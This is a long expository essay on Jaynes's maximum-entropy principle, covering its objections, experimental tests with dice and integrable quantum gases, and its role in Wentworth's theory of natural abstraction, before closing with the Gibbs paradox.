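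The rule applies only to information that Jaynes called testable, meaning that we can check definitely whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. For example, "There is at least a 90 per cent probability that the value exceeds 10" is testable. A report that somebody called Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the value might exceed 100 may be evidence of a sort, but it isn't testable.

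In an example from Jaynes, Mr. A knows the averages of two quantities and Mr. B also knows the average of a third. Mr. B's distribution has lower entropy, unless the third average is what Mr. A would have predicted. This dependence on what a person knows is part of what Jaynes meant by calling entropy anthropomorphic.

An obvious objection is that the light from a hot furnace has the same spectrum whatever anyone knows about the furnace. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, replies that a judgement can be subjective and still be right or wrong, depending on whether its predictions succeed. That seems correct, but success then depends on giving the calculation the right inputs. Besides the list of states, these are a weight for each state before any constraint applies and the constraints themselves.

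### The background measure

Suppose you know only that a ball's speed is between 0 and 2 metres per second. If you spread the probability evenly over speed, there is a 1/2 chance that the ball is slower than 1 metre per second. If you spread it evenly over kinetic energy, the chance is 1/4, because halving the speed quarters the energy. Each distribution has the greatest entropy when we calculate entropy using the variable over which it is even, and both use the same information.

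Adding a constraint doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we know only the average kinetic energy of a molecule. If we take energy as the basic variable, maxent implies that 9.5 per cent of molecules have less than a tenth of the average. If we take the three components of velocity, we get the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, and the figure is 4 per cent. Measurements of molecular speeds agree with the second calculation, but we would have no reason to prefer it if we knew only the average energy.

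Jaynes knew about this and called it the shortcoming from which the principle had suffered. His remedy was to use a different formula for continuous variables,

H = −∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/m(x)] dx,

in which m(x) is a background measure that gives the weight of each region before any constraint applies. The result, p = m e^(−λf)/Z, no longer changes when we rewrite the problem in another variable. But somebody has to supply m, and apart from a constant factor m is the distribution of a person who knows nothing except the range of possible values.

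Jaynes tried to derive m from symmetry. Suppose two people whose watches run at different speeds want to estimate the rate of some random event, and neither knows anything about the time scale. A change of units gives them no information, so both should use the same function m. The only function that allows this is proportional to 1/rate, which gives a rate between 1 and 2 per second the same weight as one between 10 and 20. The method works when a problem has enough symmetries. If there are fewer symmetries than unknown parameters, Jaynes said, it determines m only in part.

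For a gas, the usual reply is that Liouville's theorem justifies using volume in phase space as the measure, because motion preserves it. If one person applies maxent to the microstate at noon and another applies it, with equivalent information, to the microstate at 12:01, their answers will be consistent, which would not be true with most other measures. This rules out, for example, giving equal weight to equal ranges of each molecule's energy, because collisions would change that measure.

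However, phase-space volume is not the only measure that the motion preserves. We could multiply it by any function of the total energy, or of another conserved quantity, and the motion would preserve the result too. In the baker's map, we could give red points twice the weight of blue ones, and every step would preserve the difference. We could exclude most of the alternatives by assuming that the gas is ergodic, although Jaynes had hoped to avoid that assumption. Then, among gases of a given energy, volume is the only preserved measure that doesn't put weight on regions of zero volume.

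The remaining freedom in choosing a measure weakens Wentworth's argument only to a limited extent. Two people whose measures differ only by a function of the energy will disagree about how probable each energy is. But once they know the energy, they will assign the same probabilities to everything else, and so agree about what further information would be useful.

A deeper gap is that the laws of motion don't specify initial conditions, as Yvan Velenik points out in the online discussion *What are some critiques of Jaynes' approach to statistical mechanics?* (2011), so they can't show that a gas is likely to start in a region of large volume. Another participant replies that real systems are quantum-mechanical and come with a natural way of counting their states. That removes the ambiguity about variables, but giving each quantum state equal weight is still an assumption. Attard argues that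 such weights have to come from experiment or the laws of motion, and that maximising Shannon's formula can't supply them. For an isolated gas he uses the same uniform weights as Jaynes, so their disagreement there is about what justifies those weights.

### Which averages should count?

The derivation does not require f to be the energy. In the same discussion, Arnold Neumaier objects that using the average of the squared energy gives a theory that contradicts observation, and that Jaynes therefore assumes what he ought to derive. A physical reason to prefer energy itself is that the energies of separate bodies add, so the exponential splits into independent factors. The square of a total energy E₁ + E₂ contains the term 2E₁E₂, which would make two bodies statistically dependent even if they had never interacted. But this is knowledge about physics, which a person who knew only the average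 of E² would not get from maxent.

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a different objection, that the rule conflicts with ordinary probability theory. Caticha explains it with a three-sided die. Someone who knows nothing about the die gives each face probability 1/3. If this person later learns that the average is r, the rule gives face 2 the probability

p₂ = [√(4 − 3(r − 2)²) − 1] / 3.

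This is 1/3 when r = 2 and less for every other r (0.27 when r = 2.5, for example). By the rules of probability, what the person believes today should equal the average of what they might believe after learning r, weighted by how probable each r is. If all values of r from 1 to 3 are equally probable, that average is 0.236 for face 2, not 1/3. It is 1/3 only if the person is certain in advance that r is exactly 2. A person who claimed complete ignorance would therefore have to be sure that the die has no bias towards 1 or 3. The thermodynamic version is worse, since someone who knew nothing about a system would have to be certain that it was infinitely hot.

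Caticha replies that the second calculation assumes that the average number of spots is what matters about this die, so it doesn't describe complete ignorance. If we relabel the faces so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1, the same reasoning makes the die biased against a different face. Someone who knows nothing about the die has no grounds for choosing either labelling, and so should impose no constraint. By contrast, a physicist who knows that a body is in thermal equilibrium, but not its temperature, knows that the average energy is the relevant quantity. The physicist can use the Boltzmann distribution and leave β unspecified until they measure the temperature with a thermometer. Caticha says this is the most common situation in physics.

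The reply works for someone who knows nothing, but it weakens Jaynes's original claim that maxent is the way to reason from whatever information one has. Caticha allows that we may know a constraint's value without knowing whether the constraint is relevant, and says that the resulting predictions are then not guaranteed to be good. We must therefore already know which quantities are relevant to be confident in the result.

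Some defenders argue instead that the average of a distribution is not an event, so it needs no probability in advance. This is harder to maintain when the average comes from actual rolls of a die, because those rolls are events. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, examines the usual practice of setting a theoretical average equal to the observed one. He finds Jaynes's argument for this practice unsatisfactory and shows that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities.

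Suppose, as an extreme case, that you roll a six-sided die once and get a 6. The observed average is 6, and the only distribution with that average makes every future roll a 6. But Bayes's theorem, starting from equal weight on every possible bias of the die, gives another 6 a probability of only 2/7. Caticha agrees that the practice fails for small samples. The best estimate of the average also includes a term that depends on one's prior beliefs. Jaynes, he notes, left out this term, which shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Porta Mana (2009) compares maxent with direct probability calculations on fifteen such dice problems and asks when it is appropriate to set the distribution's average equal to the observed average.

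Maxent and Bayes's theorem can give different probabilities even with unlimited data. Suppose a three-sided die, numbered 1 to 3, averages exactly 2 in an endless run of rolls. Maxent gives each face a probability of 1/3, which corresponds to treating all sequences of rolls as equally likely. Bayes's theorem gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 if all possible biases are considered equally likely at the start. For dice, the assumption about biases often seems more sensible. An isolated gas has a fixed total energy, so nobody has to estimate an average from a sample. If all microstates with that energy have equal weight, each molecule in a large dilute gas has very nearly the Boltzmann distribution. Uffink's objection is therefore less serious for the gas than for the die, though the equal weights still need a justification.

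Others have tried to defend maxent by proving that it is the only consistent method of its kind. Uffink disputes this in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995). He argues that a reasonable requirement about independent systems allows a whole family of entropy formulas, only one of which is logarithmic. Defenders answer that a general method must use the same formula for every system, which leaves only the logarithmic one. In *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, Giffin and Caticha (2007) handle observed data and constraints on averages with one formula, and find that the order in which a person takes in the information can matter. These results concern how to process constraints and don't help anyone choose them.

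### Wolf's dice

The mathematician Harold Grad expressed this worry in 1967, arguing that the maxent hypothesis is unnecessary if it is correct and should not be used if it is incorrect. Jaynes thought the incorrect cases were the most useful. In *Prior Probabilities* he argued that if the information includes every constraint that actually operates in an experiment, the maxent frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely to appear. If they persistently fail to appear, some constraint is missing, and how the observed frequencies differ from the predicted ones is a clue to what it is. By 1900, for example, physicists knew that Gibbs's method combined with classical mechanics predicted the wrong heat capacities, and real entropies were always lower than the predicted ones. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels.

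Jaynes showed the same process on a small scale with dice. In the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. The post *Wolf's Dice* calculates that a fair die would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of producing the white die's exact counts. Any exact set of counts is improbable, but the most likely set for a fair die has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

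In *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?* (1978), Jaynes suggested two possible physical flaws in the die. Hollowing out the spots would have left the 6 face lightest and so most likely to land upwards. The die may also have been slightly too long in one dimension, so that the faces at its ends, 3 and 4, came up less often. The first flaw suggests a constraint on the average number of spots, which was 3.598, and the second suggests one on the combined share of 3s and 4s, which was 28.7 per cent.

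| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Misfit (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's counts | 3,246 | 3,449 | 2,897 | 2,841 | 3,635 | 3,932 | |
| Maxent, no constraint | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 271 |
| Maxent, average only | 3,059 | 3,164 | 3,272 | 3,384 | 3,500 | 3,620 | 199 |
| Maxent, both constraints | 3,287 | 3,393 | 2,823 | 2,915 | 3,731 | 3,852 | 9.4 |

The last column is χ², a standard measure of the gap between predicted and observed counts. For a correct model, it should be about 5, 4 and 3 in the three maxent rows. The model that uses only the average, as in the earlier example, fits badly. With both constraints, χ² falls to 9.4. A correct model would give a value at least that high about one time in forty, so the die may have had a smaller third flaw.

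Jaynes chose these constraints after seeing the data and took both of their values from it, so the close fit is not a successful prediction. Still, not every pair of constraints would have fit this well. Replacing the share of 3s and 4s with the share of 1s and 6s leaves a misfit of more than 130.

Riemer, Stoyan and Obreschkow (2013), in *Cuboidal Dice and Gibbs Distributions*, studied dice with deliberately unequal sides. Their own throws and earlier published data support a model with the same exponential form as the Boltzmann distribution. They also found that the surface on which the dice land can change the probabilities, so the exact shape of a die is not enough to determine them.

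### Gases with extra conserved quantities

Physicists have since run a similar test on gases. In a gas of identical point particles that can move only along a line, two particles swap velocities when they collide. The set of velocities in the gas therefore never changes, however many collisions occur, and the gas has the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution only if it started with it. Physicists call a system integrable if it has a full set of such extra conserved quantities, roughly one for every particle. Some quantum gases are nearly integrable.

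Kinoshita, Wenger and Weiss (2006), in *A Quantum Newton's Cradle*, held rubidium atoms in an array of thin tubes made of laser light, with 40 to 250 atoms in each tube. Pulses of light split the atoms in each tube into two groups, which then swung back and forth through each other. In an ordinary three-dimensional gas, a few collisions per atom would bring the velocities close to equilibrium, but these gases showed no noticeable sign of equilibrating after thousands of collisions. Applying maxent with energy and number of atoms as the only constraints would have given a wrong prediction, even for someone who knew nothing else about the gas.

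Rigol, Dunjko and colleagues (2007), in *Relaxation in a Completely Integrable Many-Body Quantum System*, kept the rule and added constraints. They simulated 30 atoms on a line of discrete sites, where no two atoms can share a site, and let them expand from a region of 150 sites into one of 600. The atoms did settle into a steady state, but the usual thermal distribution got their momenta wrong. The correct result came from

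p ∝ exp(−λ₁I₁ − λ₂I₂ − λ₃I₃ − …),

where I₁, I₂ and so on are the conserved quantities. This is Jaynes's distribution for several constraints, and physicists now call it the generalized Gibbs ensemble.

In *Experimental Observation of a Generalized Gibbs Ensemble*, Langen and colleagues (2015) tested the idea in the laboratory. They split a one-dimensional rubidium gas lengthwise into two, let the halves evolve, and used the interference between them to measure how their relative phase varied along the gas. For some ways of splitting the gas, no single temperature could describe the result. A generalized ensemble, in which different modes of vibration have different temperatures, described it well, including correlations among up to ten points. In *Generalized Hydrodynamics in Strongly Interacting 1D Bose Gases*, Malvania and colleagues (2021) studied gases in motion. They suddenly tightened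 the trap holding the atoms and compared the resulting motion with a theory that gives each short stretch of the gas its own generalized ensemble. The two agreed well over dozens of oscillations.

These results support the form of Jaynes's rule, since maximising entropy works well once the constraints are right. They also show that an observer isn't free to choose the constraints. An observer who doesn't know about the extra conserved quantities will still get the Boltzmann distribution by maximising entropy, but the gas will not relax to it.

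Being conserved isn't enough reason to include a quantity as a constraint, because most conserved quantities of an isolated quantum system are as useless as the position of molecule 17 at noon. Theorists usually keep the ones that are sums of local terms, each involving only a few neighbouring particles. In 2014 two groups found that this rule was too strict for a standard model of a chain of magnetic atoms, because an ensemble that included all the known local quantities predicted the wrong correlations. Ilievski and colleagues (2015), in *Complete Generalized Gibbs Ensembles in an Interacting Theory*, traced the error to further conserved quantities whose terms extend along the chain but weaken rapidly with distance. Adding these gave the right correlations. Like Mr. A, the theorists had left out relevant quantities, and they found them because their prediction failed.

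The right constraints can also change with time. Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Thermalization near Integrability in a Dipolar Quantum Newton's Cradle*, repeated the 2006 experiment with dysprosium, whose atoms act on one another like small magnets. The magnetic forces slightly break the extra conservation laws, by an amount the experimenters could adjust. The momenta quickly settled into a non-thermal state, then approached thermal equilibrium nearly exponentially. How many numbers an observer needs to describe such a gas therefore depends on the forces between its atoms and on how long the observer waits.

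## Maximum entropy in the theory of natural abstraction

Wentworth's theory of natural abstraction might supply the constraints that Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule needs but doesn't determine. Wentworth expects that once an observer knows a system's natural summary, the remaining uncertainty about its parts follows a maximum-entropy distribution whose constraints are set by the summary. If so, Jaynes's formula is part of the theory, and the interpretation of the distribution as a description of the observer's ignorance may be too.

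In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth puts the conjecture in a form equivalent to

P(X | S) = P(X) e^(λ(S)·f(X)) / Z, where f(X) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ.

X is the low-level state, made up of n variables, and S is the summary. Each fᵢ depends only on one variable and the few that directly influence it, and λ is a number or a short list of numbers. The prior P(X) is the distribution of X before anyone learns S. For a dilute gas, X is the microstate, the fᵢ are the energies of single molecules and λ is −β, so the summary amounts to the temperature. With a flat prior, this is the Boltzmann distribution.

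The conjecture would make abstractions much easier to compute with, which Wentworth considers its main immediate benefit. An arbitrary distribution over 100 two-valued variables takes about 10³⁰ numbers to describe, and each value of the summary has a different distribution. In the exponential form, once we know the functions fᵢ, we need only λ to describe each distribution.

But the exponential form alone means little. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) that we can get any distribution from maxent by constraining the average of its own logarithm. The conjecture is informative only because it requires λ to be short, f to be a sum of local terms, and the same f to work for every value of S. Wentworth has two partial arguments for the conjecture but no full proof.

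### Mixing along a chain

One argument uses the chain of layers in the Telephone Theorem. An observer who sees only layer Mₙ₊₁ doesn't know which state of the previous layer produced it, and so has to average over the possibilities:

P(X | Mₙ₊₁) = Σ P(X | Mₙ) P(Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), summed over the possible values of Mₙ.

Averaging blurs distributions together, which tends to raise their entropy. It is also linear, so Wentworth expects the quantities it preserves to be linear too, which makes them expected values of functions of X. If everything else blurs as much as it can, the result is the distribution with the greatest entropy for those expected values. This would help explain why the constraints in useful maxent distributions are always averages, a question he raised in the AXRP interview.

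In the whispering game described earlier, players pass on the first of two bits perfectly and mishear the second one time in ten. Suppose the second bit starts as 0 in nine games out of ten. A player who hears a 1 after a single whisper should give it only a 50 per cent chance of being right, because correct 1s and misheard 0s are equally common. After many whispers, what a player hears gives no information about the original second bit, so the probability that it was a 1 returns to 10 per cent, while the first bit is still certain.

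The entropy for a player who hears a 1 therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. Only the average entropy over everything players might hear is guaranteed not to fall, and here it rises from 0.26 bits to 0.47 bits.

The example also shows why the prior matters. Maximising ordinary entropy with the first bit as the only constraint gives the second bit a probability of 50 per cent, when the correct figure is 10 per cent. Wentworth gets the correct figure by maximising entropy relative to the prior, P(X). He adds that including P(X) shouldn't change the answer, because the expected value of ln P(X) should already be one of the conserved quantities. But in that case the calculation still uses the prior, as a constraint rather than as a factor at the front of the formula.

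Wentworth calls this argument hand-wavy, although he has checked the result by computer on small systems. He says its main gap is that, in it, information moves along a single line, so the argument can't show that f is a sum of local terms. Like the Telephone Theorem, it doesn't limit the size of the summary, and it doesn't help with a closed gas described by its complete microstates. Mixing requires either outside noise or an instrument that can't read the whole microstate.

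### Redrawing one part at a time

Wentworth's other argument uses an imaginary process. Start with a state X⁰ drawn from P(X). Pick one variable, forget its value, and draw a new value from its probabilities given all the other variables. Then repeat this many times. Statisticians call the procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to explore complicated distributions. Information that only one variable carries is lost when that variable is redrawn, while information that the others also carry survives. If F(X) is everything that survives, the final state has the distribution

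P(X | X⁰) = P(X) / Z if F(X) = F(X⁰), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3, with both equally likely in advance, and 1,000 flips give 700 heads. If we redraw one flip, we can infer the bias from the other 999, so the new flip is heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.7. After ten thousand redraws, the sequence contains almost no information about which flips were originally heads, but it still has about 700 heads. Given the bias, the probability of a particular sequence with h heads is proportional to e^(λh), where λ is about 0.85 if the probability of heads is 0.7 and −0.85 if it is 0.3. This is the conjectured form, with the number of heads as f and a uniform distribution in place of P(X).

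The bias lasts forever only in an infinitely long row of flips. In a row of ten, getting from seven heads to three takes about 65 redraws on average. In a row of 1,000, getting from 700 heads to 300 would take about 10⁴⁰ redraws.

To get the exponential form in general, Wentworth extends the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (Koopman, 1936) contains one of the original versions. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all their information about an unknown quantity Θ. For example, if measurements have normally distributed errors, their sum and sum of squares are enough to estimate both the true value and the typical error, however many measurements there are. According to the theorem, repeated independent measurements have a sufficient statistic of fixed size only if their distribution has the exponential form.

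The argument starts from the fact that each measurement changes the logarithm of the odds between possible values of Θ, and these changes add up. We can draw each change as a curve with one height for every value of Θ. If D numbers are always enough to describe the sum of the curves, the curves can vary in only D independent ways. Each measurement then contributes D numbers, each multiplied by a fixed function of Θ, and taking exponentials gives the formula. The theorem also assumes that the range of possible measurements does not depend on Θ and that the summary varies smoothly with the data. Without smoothness, a single number could encode a thousand measurements by interleaving their digits.

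Wentworth's generalized theorem replaces independent measurements with variables that each interact directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarise everything that X reveals about Θ, then

P(X | Θ) = e^(U(Θ)·Σgᵢ(X)) h(X) r(X, Θ) / Z(Θ).

Here U(Θ) is a list of at most D numbers, each gᵢ is a local term, and h doesn't involve Θ. The factor r covers exceptional variables that need not follow the exponential form. If no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a circuit of a million simple logic gates with k = 6, a ten-number summary allows fewer than 360 exceptions. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner formally proved the theorem in their 2023 critique of Wentworth's work. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* is an appendix to that critique.

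Wentworth applies the theorem with Θ as the starting state X⁰ and X as the state after many redraws. Apart from the exceptions, which he acknowledges are a nuisance, the result has the conjectured form, including the local terms that the mixing argument couldn't provide. He says it is unclear whether the information that survives redrawing is the same as the information that reaches distant layers of a chain when both are only approximate.

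A more serious problem emerged later. To use the theorem, Wentworth needed the distribution of the redrawn state to factor along the same network of influences as the original distribution. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of this was wrong and that there was an 80 per cent chance the maxent result itself was false.

A lamp with two switches shows how the factoring can fail. Suppose each switch is independently on or off with equal probability, and the lamp is lit if at least one is on. Redrawing one variable at a time never changes whether the lamp is lit. If it starts lit, the final state is equally likely to be any of the three settings that light it. Each switch is then on with probability 2/3, but both are on with probability 1/3, not the 4/9 that independence would require. The exponential form still holds in the limit of large λ because "the lamp is lit" is a local term,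 so a different proof might still work.

### Objections to the assumptions

In *A rough and incomplete review*, Nate Soares calls the results of the generalized theorem a fairly shallow consequence of an overly strong assumption. The theorem assumes that X has a small summary, but he wanted to know when and why small summaries exist. He pointed out that a small Θ doesn't guarantee a small summary. For example, if measurement errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, the true value is a single number, yet no fixed-size summary of the measurements keeps all the information about it. Wentworth agreed that he had been confusing the size of Θ with the size of the summary, and that this left a large gap. He also said he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite systems.

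Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the results depend on how we divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point, but we don't know which. If we redraw one position at a time, the side never changes, so it counts as redundant information. But if we describe the particles by their centre of mass and separation, redrawing the centre of mass can move both particles to the other side. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours variables that describe small patches of space. The reviewers were not convinced, since physicists often use centres of mass. Jaynes needed a background measure for a similar reason.

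The amount of redundant information also depends on how many variables are redrawn at once. If we know that two of the toy gas's four molecules are on the left, redrawing one molecule at a time changes nothing, because the other three determine where it is. All 2.58 bits about the arrangement therefore count as redundant. If we redraw two at a time, all six arrangements eventually become equally likely, and no information about the original arrangement remains. The *Overview* recommends redrawing several variables at once for this reason, but it notes that nobody has a principled way to choose how many.

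It also suggests looking for plateaus instead of infinite limits. A plateau is a stretch of a chain over which the information hardly falls, and the temporary non-thermal state of the dysprosium gas is a natural candidate.

### A theory built directly on Jaynes

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, makes maxent part of the definition of abstraction. For him, an abstraction is a small set of numbers used to answer a chosen set of questions, or queries. To test one, he finds the maxent distribution that fits the numbers and compares its answers with those of the real system. The average difference is the abstraction's leakiness:

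L = Σ p(Q) D[Q(real distribution) ‖ Q(maxent distribution)].

The sum is over the queries, and p(Q) is the weight given to each. D measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical.

Suppose, for example, we summarise Wolf's white die by its average of 3.598 spots. This summary doesn't leak if we ask for the average. If we ask whether a throw will be a 3 or a 4, maxent gives 33.3 per cent, while the actual share was 28.7 per cent. The leak is then 0.007 bits per throw. Adding the share of 3s and 4s to the summary removes this leak.

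The quality of an abstraction therefore depends on what someone wants to know. Millidge nevertheless thinks some abstractions are natural. A summary leaks on no query only if the real distribution is itself the maxent distribution for the numbers in the summary, and he argues that nature often produces such distributions because repeated interactions erase all information except a few quantities. For example, the sum of many independent random influences usually approaches a normal distribution, which has the greatest entropy for a given mean and variance. The parameters of such a distribution are enough to answer any query about the system as a whole, but not about a particular molecule. He presents this part of the argument as an intuitive sketch.

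Millidge adds that an observer's uncertainty plays "exactly the same role" as physical noise in this process. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the resulting distribution describes different things.

### One formula, two readings

Suppose 1,000 atoms share 1,000 units of energy. An ideal reasoner who knows only that the average is one unit per atom can use maxent to predict how many units a given atom has. Maxent assigns a probability of 1/2 to no units, 1/4 to one, 1/8 to two, and so on.

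Now suppose that the atoms exchange energy. At each step, we choose two atoms at random, and the first, if it has any units, passes one to the second. After enough steps, about 500 atoms will have no units, 250 will have one and 125 will have two. These are the same fractions, but they now describe how many atoms are in each state, regardless of what anyone knows or expects.

One of the two statements can be true while the other is false. If every atom starts with exactly one unit, no atom has zero units before the exchanges begin, but a reasoner who knows only the average should still give zero a probability of 1/2. That prediction is reasonable given the reasoner's information, but it doesn't describe the atoms correctly until they have mixed.

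Shalizi derives the exponential form without mentioning knowledge, using an argument that goes back to Boltzmann. The probability that one atom has a certain energy is proportional to the number of ways the other atoms can share the rest. Each extra unit that the atom takes cuts that number almost exactly in half, which again gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. More generally, if e(x) is the energy of a small system in state x, E is the total energy and H is the Boltzmann entropy of the surroundings, divided by k, then

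p(x) ∝ e^(H(E − e(x))) ≈ constant × e^(−βe(x)),

where β is the rate at which H changes with energy. The surroundings have to be large. If three atoms share three units, the probabilities for one atom are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which fall in a straight line instead of exponentially.

This derivation assumes that all arrangements of the whole are equally probable. People who interpret probability as frequency, typicality or objective chance can accept that assumption as readily as Jaynes can, so using the maxent formula doesn't commit anyone to interpreting its probabilities as descriptions of ignorance.

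Shalizi accepts the formula in statistical mechanics but rejects maxent as a general rule of inference. One of his objections is that an average can fall between two peaks, where hardly any real cases lie. For example, the coin with a bias of either 70 or 30 per cent lands heads half the time on average, so maxent predicts about 500 heads in 1,000 flips, give or take 16, but the real number will be close to 300 or 700. Wentworth's conjecture avoids this problem because it applies only once we know the summary, here the bias.

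The steps of Wentworth's two arguments differ in how easily they fit each reading.

| Step | As a reasoner's expectations | As a physical process |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over the previous layer | Follows from the rules of probability | Needs real noise between layers |
| Conserved expected values | What the reasoner can still predict | What the noise leaves unchanged |
| Redrawing one variable at a time | A calculation with the reasoner's model | Needs surroundings that keep randomising each part |
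| The generalized theorem | Mathematics, needing neither reading | The same |
| The prior P(X) | What the reasoner expects before learning the summary | Frequencies in a population, or the long-run result of a process |

Redrawing is the hardest step to interpret physically. In a comment on *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, Wentworth says the tricky part was finding dynamics that would conserve the natural abstractions. He chose Gibbs sampling because it appeared to do this, not because molecules behave that way. Some physical systems do behave roughly like this, such as a set of small magnets kept flipping by heat from their surroundings, but an isolated gas does not.

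Wentworth's claim that no observer of the gas can do better than the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution is about what to expect from limited information, so it depends on the reasoner's reading. That reading is not needed to claim that the molecules' speeds actually follow the distribution.

For a single gas, neither reading determines the prior by itself. As with Jaynes's background measure, the choice matters less if two people's priors differ only by a function of the energy. But if their priors differ over details that the energy doesn't depend on, no change in λ can compensate, and they may make different predictions from the same summary, like the two observers of the baker's map.

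## What Jaynes meant by calling entropy anthropomorphic

Jaynes called entropy an anthropomorphic concept on the last page of his 1965 paper on Gibbs and Boltzmann. Most of the paper is about measurement, although out of context the remark sounds like an extreme form of the ignorance reading. Jaynes insists that a theorem about entropy matters to thermodynamics only if its entropy is the one experimenters measure, and he shows that the Gibbs entropy of the Boltzmann distribution meets this standard. He then warns readers that they may be shocked to learn that thermodynamics assigns entropy only to a "thermodynamic system", not to a physical system, and that one physical system corresponds to many thermodynamic systems.

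The description of entropy as anthropomorphic seems to have come from the physicist Eugene Wigner, but the argument for it is Jaynes's own. *Many Faces of Entropy or Bayesian Statistical Mechanics* (2010) reports that Jaynes quoted Wigner as saying it, and *Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems* (2026) also credits Wigner with the idea. Both attributions may rest on Jaynes's word alone.

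### Two claims in one remark

Christoph Adami quotes the passage in *What is Information?* (2016), agrees with it, and thinks it applies equally to Shannon's entropy. The passage's statistical claim is that entropy measures how ignorant people are of the microstate. Its thermodynamic claim is that, even if we never mention molecules, entropy is "a property, not of the physical system, but of the particular experiments" that someone chooses to perform.

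The statistical claim relies on the link between entropy and volume in phase space. A smooth probability distribution has no sharp edge, so Jaynes takes the smallest region that has some chosen probability, such as 50 or 99 per cent, of containing the microstate. By a theorem of Shannon's, the choice of probability makes almost no difference to the entropy per particle of a large system. For a million flips of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the smallest set of sequences with a total probability of 99 per cent is more than 10³⁹⁰ times as large as the smallest set with 50 per cent, but the larger set gives an entropy of 0.883 bits per flip and the smaller one 0.881.

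The thermodynamic claim doesn't need any of this. In the nineteenth century, Rudolf Clausius defined a change in entropy as the heat a body absorbs divided by its temperature, added up along a reversible path:

ΔS = ∫ dQ/T.

A mole of ice absorbs 6,010 joules as it melts at 273 K, so its entropy rises by 22 joules per kelvin. A path is reversible if an experimenter could take the body back along it without leaving any change elsewhere. Following such a path requires controlling some variables, such as the temperature and the position of a piston, and the measurements show only how entropy depends on those variables. The measurements would have this limit even if matter were not made of atoms. Someone who rejects the ignorance reading of probability can therefore still accept the thermodynamic claim.

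### One crystal, several entropies

Jaynes's example is a crystal of Rochelle salt, which becomes electrically polarised when deformed. In one set of experiments, we vary its temperature and pressure and find an entropy S(T, P). In another, we vary its temperature, one component of its strain (how far it is deformed) and one component of its polarisation, and find an entropy that depends on those three variables. Jaynes says it is meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy until we have specified which variables define its state.

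The two functions in the example are different, but they can give the same value. If nobody applies a sideways force or an electric field, the crystal settles at the strain and polarisation that are normal for its temperature and pressure, and both functions give practically the same entropy. Their values differ when a force or field holds the crystal away from that strain and polarisation, because S(T, P) depends only on temperature and pressure.

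Jaynes himself raised the objection that the crystal has one true entropy, which depends on all of its variables at once. One answer, from his later work, is that a physical system always has more large-scale variables than anyone controls or observes. We could bend the crystal unevenly, or send sound waves of many frequencies through it. If we kept adding variables, we would eventually control the position and momentum of every atom. Each macrostate would then contain a single microstate, and every entropy would be zero. The list of variables has no obvious end before that point.

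### Two kinds of argon

In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) describes a case in which two people assign different entropy changes to exactly the same motion of the same atoms. It starts from a textbook problem. A partition divides a box into two equal halves, each containing one mole of gas at 300 K. Someone removes the partition, and the gases spread through each other. If they are different gases, the entropy rises by

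ΔS = −nR [f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)],

where n is the total number of moles, f is the fraction of the molecules that belong to one of the gases, and R is 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. With n = 2 and f = 1/2, this is 2R ln 2, or 11.5 joules per kelvin. If both halves contain the same gas, the entropy doesn't change at all.

The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs discussed this in the 1870s. The formula doesn't depend on how different the gases are, so the entropy would rise by 11.5 joules per kelvin however similar they were. If they were identical, it wouldn't rise at all. Later writers called this abrupt change the Gibbs paradox.

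Jaynes, who says he found the explanation in Gibbs, argues that "restoring" the original state means something different in the two cases. With different gases, it means returning every molecule to the half its kind came from, which takes work. With a single gas, we only have to put the partition back. Some molecules may have switched halves, but each half has its original temperature, pressure and composition, which is all that a thermodynamic state includes.

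Now suppose that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in whifnium, an undiscovered element. By chance, an experimenter today has A1 in the left half of the box and A2 in the right. When the experimenter removes the partition, every instrument reading stays the same, and the experimenter correctly reports that mixing argon with argon leaves the entropy unchanged. A century later, another experimenter who has whifnium prepares the same arrangement on purpose and assigns the same diffusion an entropy increase of 11.5 joules per kelvin, even though every atom could follow the same path as in the first experiment.

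The later experimenter can show that the increase has a physical meaning by replacing the partition with two pistons. One is made of whifnium, so A2 passes through it and A1 can't. Because A2 presses equally on both sides, only the A1 pushes the piston, which moves slowly to the right. As the A1 expands from half the box to the whole of it at a constant 300 K, it does work of

W₁ = RT ln 2 = 1.73 kilojoules,

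and draws the same amount of heat from the surroundings. The other piston is made of whafnium, a second imaginary element, which lets A1 through and blocks A2. It moves to the left and yields another 1.73 kilojoules. The total is 3.46 kilojoules, equal to the temperature times the entropy of mixing and enough to lift a 70-kilogram person about five metres. The two argons end up just as thoroughly mixed as if someone had simply removed the partition. An experimenter with only the whifnium piston would get half of the work and lose the chance of the rest.

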